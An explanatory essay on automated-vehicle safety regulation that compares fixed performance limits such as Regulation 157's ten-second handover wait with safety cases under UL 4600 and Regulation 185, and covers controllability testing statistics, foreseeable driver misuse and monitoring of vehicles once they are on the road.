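A small experiment can support a rating that is too optimistic. Under the standard's guidance, 20 test drivers who all succeed are enough to support C2. If only 85% of drivers could control the fault, the chance that all 20 would succeed is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. The test rules out a true success rate of 85% with the usual 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 87%, which belongs in C3. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers with no failures, and showing 99% would take 299. The test drivers also need to be as bored and trusting as real owners, which is harder to arrange than a larger sample.

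### Misuse and the safety case

ISO 26262 deals with faults. A car can also cause harm when every part works as designed, for example because its radar ignores stationary objects. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases and requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If people predictably read their phones in a Level 2 car, the manufacturer can't rely on the manual forbidding it. It has to reduce the risk, perhaps by using a camera to detect the phone or by slowing the car when the driver looks away. Regulation 157 imposes a similar duty and also covers tampering.

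The driver's behaviour links the two standards. A driver who is reading a phone is less likely to control a fault, so this foreseeable misuse should also worsen the controllability rating. If an engineer analyses faults assuming an attentive driver and leaves the distracted driver to a colleague working on misuse, the rating will be too favourable.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is aimed at vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around the safety case and lists what one has to address, but sets few pass marks. A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For a Level 3 car, one part might look like this:

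- **Claim:** Fallback users can take over safely before a motorway exit.
- **Argument:** The car asks 36 seconds ahead. The slowest person in a relevant study took 25.7 seconds, and driving settles within another 10.
- **Evidence:** The takeover studies, and logs showing that the car asks on time.

An assessor can challenge each step, for example by pointing out that a million owners probably include someone slower than the slowest of a few dozen people. The manufacturer then has to find better evidence, request the handover earlier, or add a claim that the car stops safely when nobody responds. Without the written argument, the assessor might see only the 36 seconds and assume that was more than enough time.

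Regulation 185 and GTR 26 require this kind of case and a safety management system, which is the company's own procedures for finding and fixing hazards. The manufacturer must show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities can review the case and run tests to confirm parts of it. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles once they are on the road.

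### Fixed limits or safety cases?

A fixed limit is easy to check. An inspector with a stopwatch can test in one drive whether a car strengthens its warning within four seconds and waits ten seconds before it stops. Drivers who switch makes can also expect the same minimum, which should reduce confusion in an emergency. A manufacturer cannot use its own study of unusually quick drivers to justify a shorter wait.

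Regulation 157's ten-second minimum wait can't suit every handover. It is long enough for somebody watching the road but too short for somebody asleep in a reclined seat. It can also keep a manufacturer from doing something better. If the camera shows that the driver has collapsed, there is little reason to spend ten seconds asking them to take over, yet the regulation lets the car start its stop early only after a severe technical failure. Numbers written for motorway lane keeping are also no use for a robotaxi at a traffic light that has gone out.

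A safety case can handle all of these, so rules meant to cover everything from lorries to robotaxis rely on it. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor who works on safe autonomy, welcomes the technology-neutral approach and expects it to prevent fragmented national rules.

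Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that, without independent assessment, they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. It also considers comparison with a careful human driver insufficient without objective criteria. If one company assumes that a careful driver starts to brake after one second and another assumes two, the second company's car can travel 28 m farther at 100 km/h before braking, and both companies can claim to have met the benchmark. An annex to Regulation 157 narrows this choice with a model of an attentive driver that manufacturers may use as guidance.

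Evidence about the safety of a whole system is hard to collect before it goes on sale. The EU rules for driverless vehicles, as first issued, gave an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving 20 hours a day would need 500 days to drive that long. The safety case for the first vehicles sold therefore has to rest partly on simulation and argument, and an assessor has to judge whether these are good enough.

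Monitoring can correct some mistakes later, especially if it picks up near misses. A European Commission paper from October describes a test of warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American driving study. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are fairly good, but they come from human driving, and an automated car may fail in other ways. Japan has also raised the concern that investigators may be unable to trace or reproduce the cause of a failure in an end-to-end system, which makes it harder to show that an update has fixed it.

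What counts as safe driving varies with the vehicle and the road, so a safety case suits it. The time people need to look up, understand a scene and steady the car depends much less on who built the car, and enough experiments exist to set a minimum. Regulators could therefore keep a fixed minimum for planned handovers, with an exception for a driver who has clearly collapsed, and let manufacturers use the safety case to justify anything beyond that minimum. The October change requests would partly do this by making escalating warnings and a fallback compulsory. As summarised, however, they do not add a minimum number of seconds, so each manufacturer would still decide how long its own users need.
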